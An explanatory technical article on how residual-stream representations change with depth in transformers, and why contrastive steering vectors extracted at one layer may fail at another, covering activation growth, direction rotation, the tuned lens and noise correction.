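# Layer-wise semantic drift in transformers and why steering vectors may fail at other layers

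## The residual stream and how a steering vector is made

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while the model runs, to change its behaviour without changing its weights. For example, adding one such vector makes a chatbot flatter its user more, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. Researchers add the vector at a particular depth in the network, and a vector that works at one depth may work badly, or not at all, at another. Understanding why requires knowing what the model holds at each depth and how researchers get the vector.

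### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an ID number, and a table in the model turns the ID into a vector called the token's embedding. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of the word "cat", which might be token 1777 and have an embedding that begins with 0.41 and has thousands of entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, or blocks, and a final step turns it into a probability for every token that could come next. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open chat model from Meta used in much of the early work on steering, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

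A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{block}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$, and $h_0$ is the embedding. The formula omits the vectors at earlier positions, which the block also uses. Each block adds to the vector twice, as *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) writes out in full. The first addition comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the second comes from a feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on each position separately. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the output of every block so far.

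*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Layers take their input from the stream and add their output to it, but the stream itself computes nothing. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. An activation is the value of the stream at one layer and one token position.

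Because every step is an addition, every activation in a model has the same number of entries. Nothing stops a researcher from taking a vector at layer 13 and adding it at layer 2 or layer 30. The code will run. (Between models it may not. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steers four models, three of which have 4,096 entries per activation, while Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584.)

The vector may not mean the same thing at layer 30. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that if you rotate the stream and every matrix that touches it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. The 700th entry of an activation therefore has no meaning by itself. A direction in the stream means something only because some layers add along it and others respond to it.

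There is still some reason to expect continuity between layers, because a layer that adds a little to a large total leaves most of it unchanged. Braun credits these additive connections with keeping features in roughly consistent directions. But the formula also allows a later layer to copy information into a new direction and cancel the old one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, use the term representational drift for the possibility that different layers represent the same feature differently. Semantic drift, the narrower case that matters for steering, is a change with depth in the direction that carries a given concept, or in what that direction does.

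### Contrastive Activation Addition

The usual way to make a steering vector is to compare activations on text that shows a concept with activations on text that does not. An early version, Activation Addition, used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one activation from the other. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) instead averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise from any single pair. Their method, CAA, is still the standard. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), for example, uses it for its own vectors because it is simpler and better supported.

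The method starts with multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. For example, one question for "myopic reward", a preference for small immediate gains, offers ten dollars now or a hundred dollars after a week. The researcher makes two copies of the question and ends one with the letter of the myopic answer and the other with the letter of the patient answer, so the two prompts differ only in that letter.

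The model then processes both prompts, and the researcher records the activation at the chosen layer, at the position of the answer letter. At that position the stream holds information about the letter itself, but also whatever the earlier layers have worked out about the choice it stands for. Subtracting the second activation from the first removes what the two prompts share, which is nearly everything: the topic, the wording, the format. The steering vector is the average of these differences over all $N$ questions:

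$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_{\ell,i}^{+} - a_{\ell,i}^{-}\right)$$

where $a_{\ell,i}^{+}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for the copy of question $i$ that shows the behaviour, and $a_{\ell,i}^{-}$ the activation for the other copy. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so this is a difference of means, and the arithmetic would come out the same if someone shuffled the pairs. What pairing buys is balance. Both sets contain the same questions, so the subject matter cannot leak into the vector.

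To steer, the researcher runs the model on a new prompt and adds the vector, times a multiplier $\alpha$, to the activation at the chosen layer:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

Panickssery and colleagues add the steering vector at every token position after the user's prompt. A positive multiplier increases the behaviour and a negative one reduces it. In one demonstration, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector added at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, at a multiplier of 2, the model praises the plan. At a multiplier of −2, the model declines to recommend the plan and mentions sugar and fat. Making such a vector takes under five minutes on one graphics processor because it requires only forward passes, with no training.

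This procedure involves two choices of layer. The extraction layer is the one whose activations are averaged, and the injection layer is the one where the vector is added. In ordinary CAA they are the same layer, and each layer has its own vector, called its native vector. Panickssery and colleagues chose layer 13 after trying all the layers, and *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes a similar practice in current work, where researchers pick the layer by its results on held-out data. The two formulas don't require the layers to match, though, and Panickssery and colleagues also tried their layer 13 vectors at other layers.

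### A worked example

Three dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two questions give these activations at layer 13:

| | Shows the behaviour | Shows the opposite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Question 2 | (4, 0, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | (2, −2, −1) |
| Average | (3.5, 0.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | (2, −1, 0) |

The steering vector is (2, −1, 0). The differences from the two questions agree in the first entry and cancel in the third. With only two questions, we can't tell whether the second entry reflects the behaviour or something odd about question 2.

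On a new prompt, the model's activation at layer 13 is (1, 2, 2). Steering with a multiplier of 1 changes it to (3, 1, 2), and a multiplier of −1 changes it to (−1, 3, 2). Layer 14 then takes the changed activation as its input.

### How large and in which direction

Whether a multiplier of 1 makes a large or small change depends on the length of the steering vector relative to the activation. The vector (2, −1, 0) has length $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24, and the activation (1, 2, 2) has length 3, so the vector is about three quarters as long as the activation. At a layer where activations typically have length 30, the same vector with the same multiplier would be only about 7 per cent as long.

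This ratio is the dose: the size of the added vector divided by the typical size of activations at the injection layer. Raj defines it as

$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\, m_\ell}{r_\ell}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the length of the steering vector, which Raj sets to the same value for every behaviour within a layer, and $r_\ell$ is the average length of unsteered activations there. The ratio matters because each block begins with layer normalisation, a step that rescales its input to a standard size. What reaches the rest of the block depends on the vector's share of the total rather than on its raw length. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) works out the extreme case: the later blocks' combined output stays within a fixed bound however high the multiplier goes, while the added vector keeps growing. Turn the multiplier up far enough and the vector swamps everything those blocks contribute.

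Activations in real models vary in size with depth about as much as in the toy example. Panickssery and colleagues note that activations generally grow exponentially from the first layer to the last, so a constant multiplier has a different relative strength at every layer. They still used one when comparing layers, and acknowledge that this could have skewed which layer came out best. The raw lengths of steering vectors also vary, by more than a hundredfold across layers in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026). *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that an edit of fixed strength could be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another, so it sets strength as a fraction of each activation's own length. *Representational Control* instead measures its "dose" against the spread of activations along the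 steering direction, so strengths from different papers are not directly comparable.

Direction needs its own measure. Cosine similarity compares where two vectors point and ignores how long they are:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, and is 0 for perpendicular ones. The two differences in the worked example, (2, 0, 1) and (2, −2, −1), have a cosine similarity of 0.45.

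A cosine of 0.45 between unrelated vectors is unremarkable in three dimensions but would be extremely unlikely in 4,096, where almost all pairs of random directions are nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the axes so that one vector lies along the first axis, and scale the other to length 1, the cosine is the first entry of that other vector. The squares of its $d$ entries add up to 1, and all entries have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/d$. The cosine of two random directions therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.016 for $d = 4096$. Its average absolute value is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, or 0.012.

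The cosine between random directions is the baseline for judging a measured cosine. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) built vectors to make a model acknowledge hints it had received, one vector for each of four kinds of hint. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four had cosines between 0.49 and 0.82 with one another, compared with 0 ± 0.02 for random directions.

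Two vectors can be more similar than chance and still point in mostly different directions. At $d = 4096$, a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above chance, so it is almost certainly not an accident, but only a tenth of one vector's length lies along the other. This chance baseline also assumes that all directions are equally likely, which is not true of activations. Belrose and colleagues describe a few dimensions with very high variance, and two vectors with large entries in the same few dimensions will look similar whatever concepts they represent. A constant offset shared by all activations does not affect a difference of means, because the subtraction removes it.

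Work on depth often uses two other tools, the logit lens and the linear probe. The logit lens applies the model's final output step, a normalisation followed by the matrix that gives every token a score, to an activation from the middle of the network. It shows which tokens the activation would favour if the remaining layers added nothing. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train to detect whether a concept is present in an activation. It computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and compares the result with a cutoff. A successful probe shows that the information exists at that layer, but the model may not use it.

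### From layer 13 to layer 25

Suppose a vector from layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat reliably changes the model's behaviour when a researcher adds it at that layer. What would have to be true for it to work at layer 25 too?

*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) observes that the effect of a fixed vector depends on the activation it is added to and on the computation that follows. Both are different at layer 25. For the vector to work there, the concept would have to lie in much the same direction. If layer 25 carried the toy behaviour along (1, 2, 0), the vector (2, −1, 0) would be perpendicular to it and would add none of it. The vector's strength would also have to suit activations that have grown over twelve more layers. Finally, the few remaining layers would still have to use the concept in choosing the next token, because even a perfect vector does nothing if earlier layers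 have already settled the relevant decision.

The vector must also be accurate enough to work at other layers. If it works at layer 13, it contains some of the concept, but it also contains incidental features of the questions used to make it, like the doubtful second entry in the worked example. An error that was harmless at layer 13 might do damage at layer 25. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold, and each failure looks the same to the researcher, who adds the vector and doesn't see the expected change in behaviour.

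## How representations change with depth

Four changes between layer 13 and layer 25 can matter for a steering vector. Activations can grow, the concept can go from absent to present, the direction that represents it can rotate, and the rest of the network can use that direction for something else. These changes usually happen together in real models, but each needs a different remedy, so it helps to consider them separately.

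### Four kinds of change

Suppose the behaviour in the earlier worked example is flattery, with the native vector (2, −1, 0) and activations of length 3. The table compares an earlier layer with a later one in four versions of this toy model. In each version one thing changes and the other three stay fixed.

| What changes | Native vector, earlier layer | Native vector, later layer | Activation length | Effect of the direction on the output |
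|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | (2, −1, 0) | (8, −4, 0) | 3, then 12 | A more flattering reply |
| Presence | (0, 0, 0) | (2, −1, 0) | 3 at both | A more flattering reply |
| Direction | (2, −1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | 3 at both | A more flattering reply |
| Use | (2, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) | 3 at both | First a more flattering reply, later only a higher score for the word "great" |

When only the size of the representations changes between layers, a steering vector from the earlier layer still points in the right direction at the later layer, but it is too short. Its dose falls from about 75 per cent to about 19 per cent, and multiplying the vector by 4 fully corrects this.

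If a layer does not yet represent the concept, the two sets of examples have the same average activation there, so a researcher cannot extract a steering vector. Adding a later layer's vector at this layer might still work, because the vector stays in the residual stream until some block cancels it.

No multiplier helps when the direction turns, because a larger dose just adds more of the wrong thing.

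A change in how the model uses a direction is the hardest to spot because the geometry stays the same. The native vectors at the two layers have a cosine similarity of 1 and the steering strength is right, but at the later layer the vector adds the word "great" to a reply that still disagrees with the user.

Only the last two changes are semantic drift. Growth affects how strongly a steering vector must be scaled, and presence determines at which layers a researcher can extract one.

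### Activations grow

Activations grow with depth because of where normalisation is applied. In most current models, each block normalises its own copy of the input and leaves the residual stream itself unchanged. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out that each block then adds its output to this unnormalised stream, so the stream gets longer with depth instead of collapsing. A block could in principle shorten the stream by adding the negative of something already in it. But the block receives only a rescaled copy of the stream, so adding something new and larger is easier than matching the length of what it would have to cancel.

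*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that activation length grows by about 11 per cent per layer in GPT-2 small (doubling about every seven layers), 8 per cent in Gemma-2-2B (about every nine) and 33 per cent in Qwen3-8B-Base (about every two and a half). A linear model of how activations change from layer to layer, with length included as a variable, recovered all three rates to within a few per cent. This fits steady growth better than a few sudden jumps.

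*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compared five layers in each of three other models. Across those layers, the average activation length grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama, so a vector of fixed length would be almost nine times as large relative to the activations at the first of the five Llama layers as at the last. At any given layer, activations in GPT-J and Pythia are between 4.8 and 20.1 times as long as in Llama, so a multiplier copied from one model to another can produce a very different relative strength.

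In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. Activations grew with depth and moved further apart, as earlier work going back to 2023 had found in other models. But the average cosine similarity between activations from different prompts hardly changed, staying around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia.

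The Pythia figure also shows that raw cosines between activations can mislead. Two unrelated prompts have a cosine of 0.8 there, presumably because their activations share a large offset, which would cancel out in a steering vector.

Transformers can be built so that the residual stream grows much less with depth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) changes the blocks so that each one adds its output at right angles to the stream and in a controlled amount, which cut the length of the stream about 120-fold in one model. Other designs also treat growth as a defect and damp it. *LayerRoPE* (2026) instead interprets growth as a signal the network learns during training. On this account, the length and angle of an activation together encode how deep in the network it is, and successive layers trace an arc of about 143 degrees. This large turn doesn't show how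 far the direction for any concept turns, because the arc may come from a component that all inputs share at a given layer, and subtracting one activation from another at that layer would remove it.

Growth in activation length is easy to correct for when steering. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found in seven models that activation lengths cluster tightly around their average, and more tightly in models with more dimensions. A layer's typical activation length is therefore a reasonable reference for setting the strength of a steering vector there.

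### Concepts appear partway through

Panickssery and colleagues looked for the layer at which each behaviour shows up in the activations. They plotted the activations at the answer letter in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. The points for "A" separate from the points for "B" at every layer because the tokens are different, so the separation that matters is between answers that show the behaviour and answers that do not.

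For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, the plot shows no such separation at layer 9 and a clear one at layer 10. The other behaviours have a similar jump about a third of the way through the network. A researcher can still compute a difference of means at layer 9, but the resulting vector has little to do with refusal.

The jump may look more abrupt than it is. PCA plots show only the two directions with the most variance, so refusal could already be present at layer 9 along a direction with less variance and appear in the plots only once that variance grows. A linear probe at each layer would better test when the information first exists. The plots do show when the behaviour becomes one of the main differences between the activations, which is probably more relevant to a difference of means.

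### Two ways for a direction to turn

The layer formula also determines how a native vector can change. Averaging it over both sets of examples and subtracting gives

$$v_\ell = v_{\ell-1} + \bar{b}_\ell$$

where $\bar{b}_\ell$ is the average output of block $\ell$ on examples that show the concept, minus its average output on examples that do not. Each native vector is the previous one plus whatever the block contributes to the contrast.

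A block can replace the old direction, or keep it and add a new one. Adding (−1, 3, 0) to (2, −1, 0) gives (1, 2, 0), which is orthogonal to the original vector, so nothing of the old direction is left. Adding (2, 4, 0) instead gives (4, 3, 0), which still contains the original vector in full but has a cosine of only 0.45 with it.

The second case has a simple general form. If everything that later blocks add to the contrast is perpendicular to the earlier vector $v_a$, then the cosine between $v_a$ and the later vector $v_b$ is

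$$\cos(v_a, v_b) = \frac{\|v_a\|}{\|v_b\|}$$

If blocks make a contrast four times as long by adding components orthogonal to it, its cosine with the original is 0.25, even though no block has erased anything. A low cosine between two native vectors can therefore result from either replacement or addition. The old vector is useless for steering after a replacement, but after an addition it still supplies part of what the later layers normally receive.

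### The tuned lens

The logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its intermediate layers, provided early evidence that directions change their meaning with depth. If directions kept their meaning, the lens would show a rough version of the model's prediction in the middle of the network. It does this reasonably well for GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues found that it often fails for other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gives no sensible predictions before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked token is often the word the model has just read instead of a plausible next word.

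The logit lens is also biased towards some tokens, whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias as the mismatch between the average token probabilities from the lens and those from the model's final layer. The mismatch was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, applies a learned map to the activation before the output step:

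$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each layer has its own map, which Belrose and colleagues call a translator, made up of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$. The vector accounts for the average output of the later blocks. The logit lens treats their outputs as zero, but the network may rely on a constant contribution from them. The matrix can rotate, stretch and mix directions, so it corrects for a change of basis between layer $\ell$ and the end of the network.

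Belrose and colleagues train a translator by keeping the model fixed and adjusting $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the resulting token probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. Because the target is the model's prediction rather than the correct next word, training does not reward the translator for learning facts the model does not use. The tuned lens was much less biased and gave far better predictions at every depth.

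A matrix was necessary partly because a handful of dimensions are very large. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance, the table of how an activation's entries vary together. After removing those two, Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance drifts smoothly with depth, becoming less alike between layers that are further apart. A translator trained at one layer usually worked at nearby layers with a modest loss, and the loss was larger where the covariances were less alike (a rank correlation of −0.78).

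The correction $b_\ell$ doesn't affect a steering vector, because it is a constant and cancels in the subtraction. But the vector that best matches $v_{13}$ at the end of the network is $A_{13}v_{13}$, which may point in a very different direction from $v_{13}$ if the matrix $A_{13}$ is far from the identity.

The translator results do not establish that concepts keep their content and only change coordinates, because a translator must approximate everything the remaining layers do, including new computation. If a later block turns "the capital of France" into "Paris", the translator has to approximate that step too, and nothing in its training separates new computation from a change of coordinates. The covariance results are limited in a different way, because they describe the activations as a whole, and one concept could stay in place while most of the others move.

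A newer tool from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, replaces the trained map with a calculation of how small changes at each layer affect later token scores, averaged over many inputs. It is also meant to correct for the mismatch between early and final layers. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the plain logit lens beat it at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The tool failed on those models, but this is weak evidence against drift in general because the uncorrected logit lens already worked on GPT-2.

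### How fast concept directions turn

The direct way to measure how a steering vector turns with depth is to build it at many layers and compare the results. Panickssery and colleagues did this for myopic reward in Llama 2 and found that vectors from nearby layers are more alike than vectors from distant ones. Similarity falls more slowly with distance in the second half of the network. The researchers suggest that once the model has extracted a concept, the concept's representation becomes more stable.

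In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found vectors turning much faster from layer to layer. They used nine methods to build risk-taking vectors in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3 families. The methods used instructions to take risks in a card game, descriptions of a thrill-seeking person, or the model's own choices in the game. They compared each vector with its counterparts at other layers in the middle of the network.

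The absolute cosine between directions two layers apart was about 0.5, and at eight layers apart it was close to the level for random directions. This held in all four models and every family of methods. If the cosine halves every two layers, it falls to 0.06 after eight, so the direction appears to turn steadily with depth rather than change abruptly at one layer.

The one exception was Risk-Persona, a vector built by asking the model to play a bold, risk-seeking character. Its versions from different layers had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 to 0.5 even 14 to 16 layers apart.

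The individual directions changed from layer to layer, but the relations between them mostly stayed the same. Two vectors that were similar at one layer tended to be similar at another, and two that were nearly perpendicular stayed that way. A layer that rotated every direction in the same way would produce this pattern, because it would preserve the angles between them. Kocielnik and colleagues fitted a regression to 1,296 cosines between pairs of methods. The methods' families explained 60 per cent of the variation, and depth explained another 4.5 per cent.

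Part of this stability is uninformative, because two unrelated vectors stay nearly perpendicular under almost any transformation. The persistence of high cosines within a family is informative, but those cosines rose somewhat over roughly the first half of the network before levelling off. A common rotation is therefore a decent approximation for the second half and a poorer one for the first.

It is better to compare two vectors layer by layer and then average the cosines than to average each vector over the layers first. Averaging the vectors first mixes directions that are almost perpendicular, and in this study the choice changed the result about eightfold.

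### A result that points the other way

Nguyen and colleagues compared their vectors for acknowledging hints across layers and got very different results. They took each vector from the layer where a linear probe best predicted whether the model would acknowledge the hint. In Gemma-3 12B, this was layer 15 for a hint from a Stanford professor, layer 12 for a hint in the metadata, and layer 41 for an unethical insider tip. The cosine similarity was 0.82 between the professor and insider vectors, which are 26 layers apart, and 0.49 between the metadata and insider vectors, which are 29 layers apart.

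The vectors in these comparisons differ in the hint as well as the layer. The difference in hints should, if anything, lower the cosines, which makes the contrast with risk-taking even starker. A second comparison, in the same model, keeps the professor hint and varies the set of test questions. Vectors from layers 10 and 15 have a cosine of 0.78. A vector from layer 27, made from all the question sets pooled, has a cosine of 0.72 with the layer 10 vector and 0.91 with the layer 15 vector. However, the pooled vector shares examples with the other two, so shared sampling noise may raise these last two cosines.

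Nguyen and colleagues note that the vectors that fail to align with the others come from very early layers, between 1 and 7. The vector for the fourth hint, about hacking a grader, came from layer 7 and had cosines between −0.13 and −0.20 with the other three. A vector from layer 3 was also nearly unrelated to the rest. The concept may not have formed yet in these layers, as with refusal before layer 10 in Llama 2.

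Their smaller models do not fit that rule. In Gemma-3 4B, the metadata and grader vectors come from adjacent layers, 32 and 33, but have a cosine similarity of 0.05, so depth can't explain why they differ.

Why do the two studies disagree? Four explanations are worth considering.

**Model family.** Kocielnik and colleagues did not test a Gemma model, and Gemma may change its directions less with depth. Activations in Gemma-2-2B grew more slowly per layer than in the other two models that *Intrinsic Structure* measured, which hints at this because slower growth leaves less room for each layer's additions to turn a direction. But Gemma-3 4B shows no consistent alignment, and directions persist fairly well in Qwen-3.5 9B. Two of the Qwen model's vectors, for different question sets at layer 9, have a cosine of 0.46, and their cosines with a third at layer 16 are 0.33 and 0.42. Seven layers made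 little difference, whereas the risk vectors in Qwen2.5-7B were almost unrecognisable after eight. The two Qwen models are from different generations, so this comparison is only suggestive.

**Shared high-variance dimensions.** A few dimensions that vary a lot at every layer could make the hint vectors look alike, and a comparison with random directions would not reveal this. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification* notes that "massive activations", which are very large entries, stay roughly constant across inputs, so they cancel in a difference of means. The dimensions that Belrose and colleagues found do vary, so they need not cancel. The unaligned grader vector is only weak evidence against this explanation because it comes from layer 7, and the dominant dimensions may appear later. Removing the highest-variance dimensions and recomputing the cosines would show whether the explanation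 is right.

The extraction method looks like the best explanation for why some vectors persist across many layers. Most of the risk vectors come from a single position, the last token of the prompt. The vectors that persist in both studies, Risk-Persona and the hint vectors, are averages over text the model wrote. The hint vectors compare reasoning that acknowledges the hint with reasoning that does not.

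How a steering vector is built could plausibly affect its stability across layers. At the last prompt token, successive layers compute the first word of the answer, so much of what distinguishes the examples there may be temporary. Averaging over a long response reduces the influence of token-specific computation and keeps what is common to the whole passage. That could include the concept, but also vocabulary, since bold and cautious responses use different words, and information about the words enters the residual stream with the embedding. A vector could therefore be stable across depth simply because it reflects word choice. Neither study tested this explanation, which would require building the same vector both ways in the same model.

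Whether a vector persists may depend on the kind of concept it represents. A model acknowledges a hint over many sentences but chooses a number of cards in a single decision, so perhaps only the first needs a lasting representation. Subject matter alone can't explain the difference, because Risk-Persona persists and the other risk vectors do not. A persona may also be more lasting than an instruction, but the kind of concept and the extraction method vary together in these data.

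Estimation noise could also make the native vectors at two layers look less similar than the concept's true representations are, and distinguishing it from drift requires a separate test. Noise probably explains some of the results in the smaller models. Nguyen and colleagues made a second set of vectors from templated text instead of the model's own reasoning. At the same layer, the two vectors for the professor hint had a cosine of 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, but 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. When two estimates of the same concept differ this much at one layer, a difference between layers is weak evidence that the representation changes with depth.

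A low cosine similarity between steering vectors does not prove that steering will fail. Nguyen and colleagues trained vectors directly to produce the target text. These vectors were almost perpendicular to the difference-of-means vectors at the same layer but had similar effects on behaviour, so more than one direction can work.

### Following single features through the layers

A difference of means combines everything that distinguishes two sets of examples, so its direction could change across layers because one feature rotates or because several appear and disappear. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to distinguish these cases. They are small networks that express an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, where each direction ideally represents one feature.

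A multi-layer sparse autoencoder learns one dictionary for all layers. Each feature has a single direction, so a feature active at both layer 13 and layer 25 has the same direction at both. However, a concept whose direction changes with depth may appear as several features, each active over a few layers. This looks the same as one concept fading while another becomes active.

A crosscoder gives each feature one activation value shared across layers, but a separate decoder vector for each layer. The lengths of these vectors show how strongly the feature is present at each layer, and the cosines between them show how much its direction changes. However, a feature whose direction stays constant may still affect the output differently at different layers, and a dictionary trained only to reconstruct activations will not detect this.

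### From understanding the input to choosing a word

Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) argue in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* that a model's first layers turn text into abstract concepts, its middle layers reason with those concepts, and its last layers turn the result back into words. If asked for the capital of France, the model would first represent the question, then arrive at Paris, then produce the word in the right language.

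To test this, they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct the same questions in English and in other languages, and compared activations at the last token. The cosine between two versions of the same question rises, stays high through the middle layers, and falls near the end. The cosine between two different questions in the same language instead falls, stays low, and then rises again. So the middle layers mostly reflect what the question is about, while the last layers mostly reflect the language of the answer. The pattern held across four sets of reasoning and mathematics problems.

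This is good evidence that the content of the residual stream changes, but only indirect evidence about what the model uses, since two activations can be similar without the model using what they share. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* leaves out the final layers on the assumption that activations there lie mostly along the direction of the answer token, which reflects reading out the answer rather than working it out. Factual answers do line up with the output late in the network, but testing whether steering stops working at the same point requires experiments that add vectors at each layer.

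Shao and colleagues found that activations at neighbouring layers towards the end of the middle stage have cosine similarities above 0.95, for example in layers 23 to 28 of one model. They call these layers idle, which may be too strong, because at a cosine of 0.95 a block can still add a perpendicular vector a third as long as the activation, easily enough to change a single concept. The risk vectors changed direction much faster, with cosines of 0.5 after two layers. This is perhaps because the large part of an activation that all examples share changes slowly, and it cancels in the subtraction that produces the risk vectors.

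These layers may not be a good place to steer, even if they are idle. A vector moved from layer 23 to layer 28 might keep its direction and need only a small change in strength, but few layers remain after layer 28 to use the concept for anything other than choosing the next token.

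## Noise and confounds in difference-of-means vectors

Each native vector is an average over a limited number of examples, so it contains random error. This error can give two vectors from different layers a low cosine similarity even if the concept's direction is the same at both layers. Two vectors can also have a high cosine similarity only because both contain the same unintended feature of the examples. Collecting more examples reduces the random error but does not remove the unintended feature.

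### What averaging removes

Write the difference between the two activations for question $i$ as

$$d_i = c + f + r_i$$

Here $c$ is the contribution of the concept, $f$ is the contribution of a confound, and $r_i$ is the part specific to question $i$. A confound is a feature that differs systematically between the two sets of examples but is not the intended concept. If every flattering reply in the data is longer than its counterpart, $f$ includes a direction for length. The residuals $r_i$ average to zero over all the questions the researcher could have drawn, because anything that does not average to zero belongs to $c$ or $f$.

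The steering vector is the average over $N$ questions:

$$v = c + f + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

The last term is the estimation noise. Let $S$ be the covariance matrix of the residuals. Its trace $\text{tr}(S)$, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the average squared norm of a residual. If the questions are independent, the products of different residuals cancel on average, so the squared norm of the sum is about $N\,\text{tr}(S)$. The noise is this sum divided by $N$, so its squared norm is about $\text{tr}(S)/N$. This squared error shrinks as $1/N$, but $f$ stays the same size as the researcher adds questions. If ten thousand pairs all have the same length difference, their mean difference is a very precise estimate of flattery plus length.

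Let $m = c + f$ be the mean difference that an unlimited supply of questions would give. The noise is usually spread over many dimensions, so it is nearly perpendicular to $m$, and by Pythagoras the squared length of $v$ is about $\|m\|^2 + \text{tr}(S)/N$. The cosine between the estimate and its target is then

$$\cos(v, m) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{\text{tr}(S)}{N\|m\|^2}}}$$

Suppose $\text{tr}(S) = 9\|m\|^2$, so that the difference for a single question is typically about three times as long as the mean difference.

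| Pairs ($N$) | Length of the noise, relative to $m$ | Cosine with $m$ | Cosine between two independent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Typically, ten pairs give a vector that is almost half noise by length, and a hundred give a good one. A particular sample can do better or worse, especially if a few dimensions hold most of the variance.

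### Telling noise from drift

With ten pairs each, two researchers who use different questions at the same layer would get vectors with a cosine of about 0.53, or an angle of about 58 degrees. If they had worked at different layers, they might mistake that angle for a change in the concept's direction.

The noise model suggests a way to correct for this. Split the questions at random into halves A and B, estimate the vector for layer $\ell$ from half A, and estimate the vector for layer $k$ from half B. The two errors are independent, so noise multiplies the true cosine by each estimate's cosine with its own target. The size of that reduction can be measured at a single layer, because the vectors from the two halves there have the same target and differ only through noise. Dividing the reduction out gives

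$$\cos(m_\ell, m_k) \approx \frac{\cos(v_\ell^A, v_k^B)}{\sqrt{\cos(v_\ell^A, v_\ell^B)\,\cos(v_k^A, v_k^B)}}$$

This is a calculation from the model above, not an experimental finding about steering vectors. Psychologists use the same formula, called "correction for attenuation", to compare scores from unreliable tests.

Suppose the vectors for layers 13 and 25 have a cosine of 0.40 when they are computed from different halves of the data. If the split-half cosines are 0.64 at layer 13 and 0.49 at layer 25, the corrected value is 0.40/0.56, or 0.71, and more than half of the apparent loss of similarity was noise. If both split-half cosines are 0.95, the corrected value is 0.42 and the direction really has changed. Averaging over many random splits helps because a single split can be unrepresentative. When a split-half cosine is close to zero, the correction becomes unreliable because it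 divides by a number that is mostly noise.

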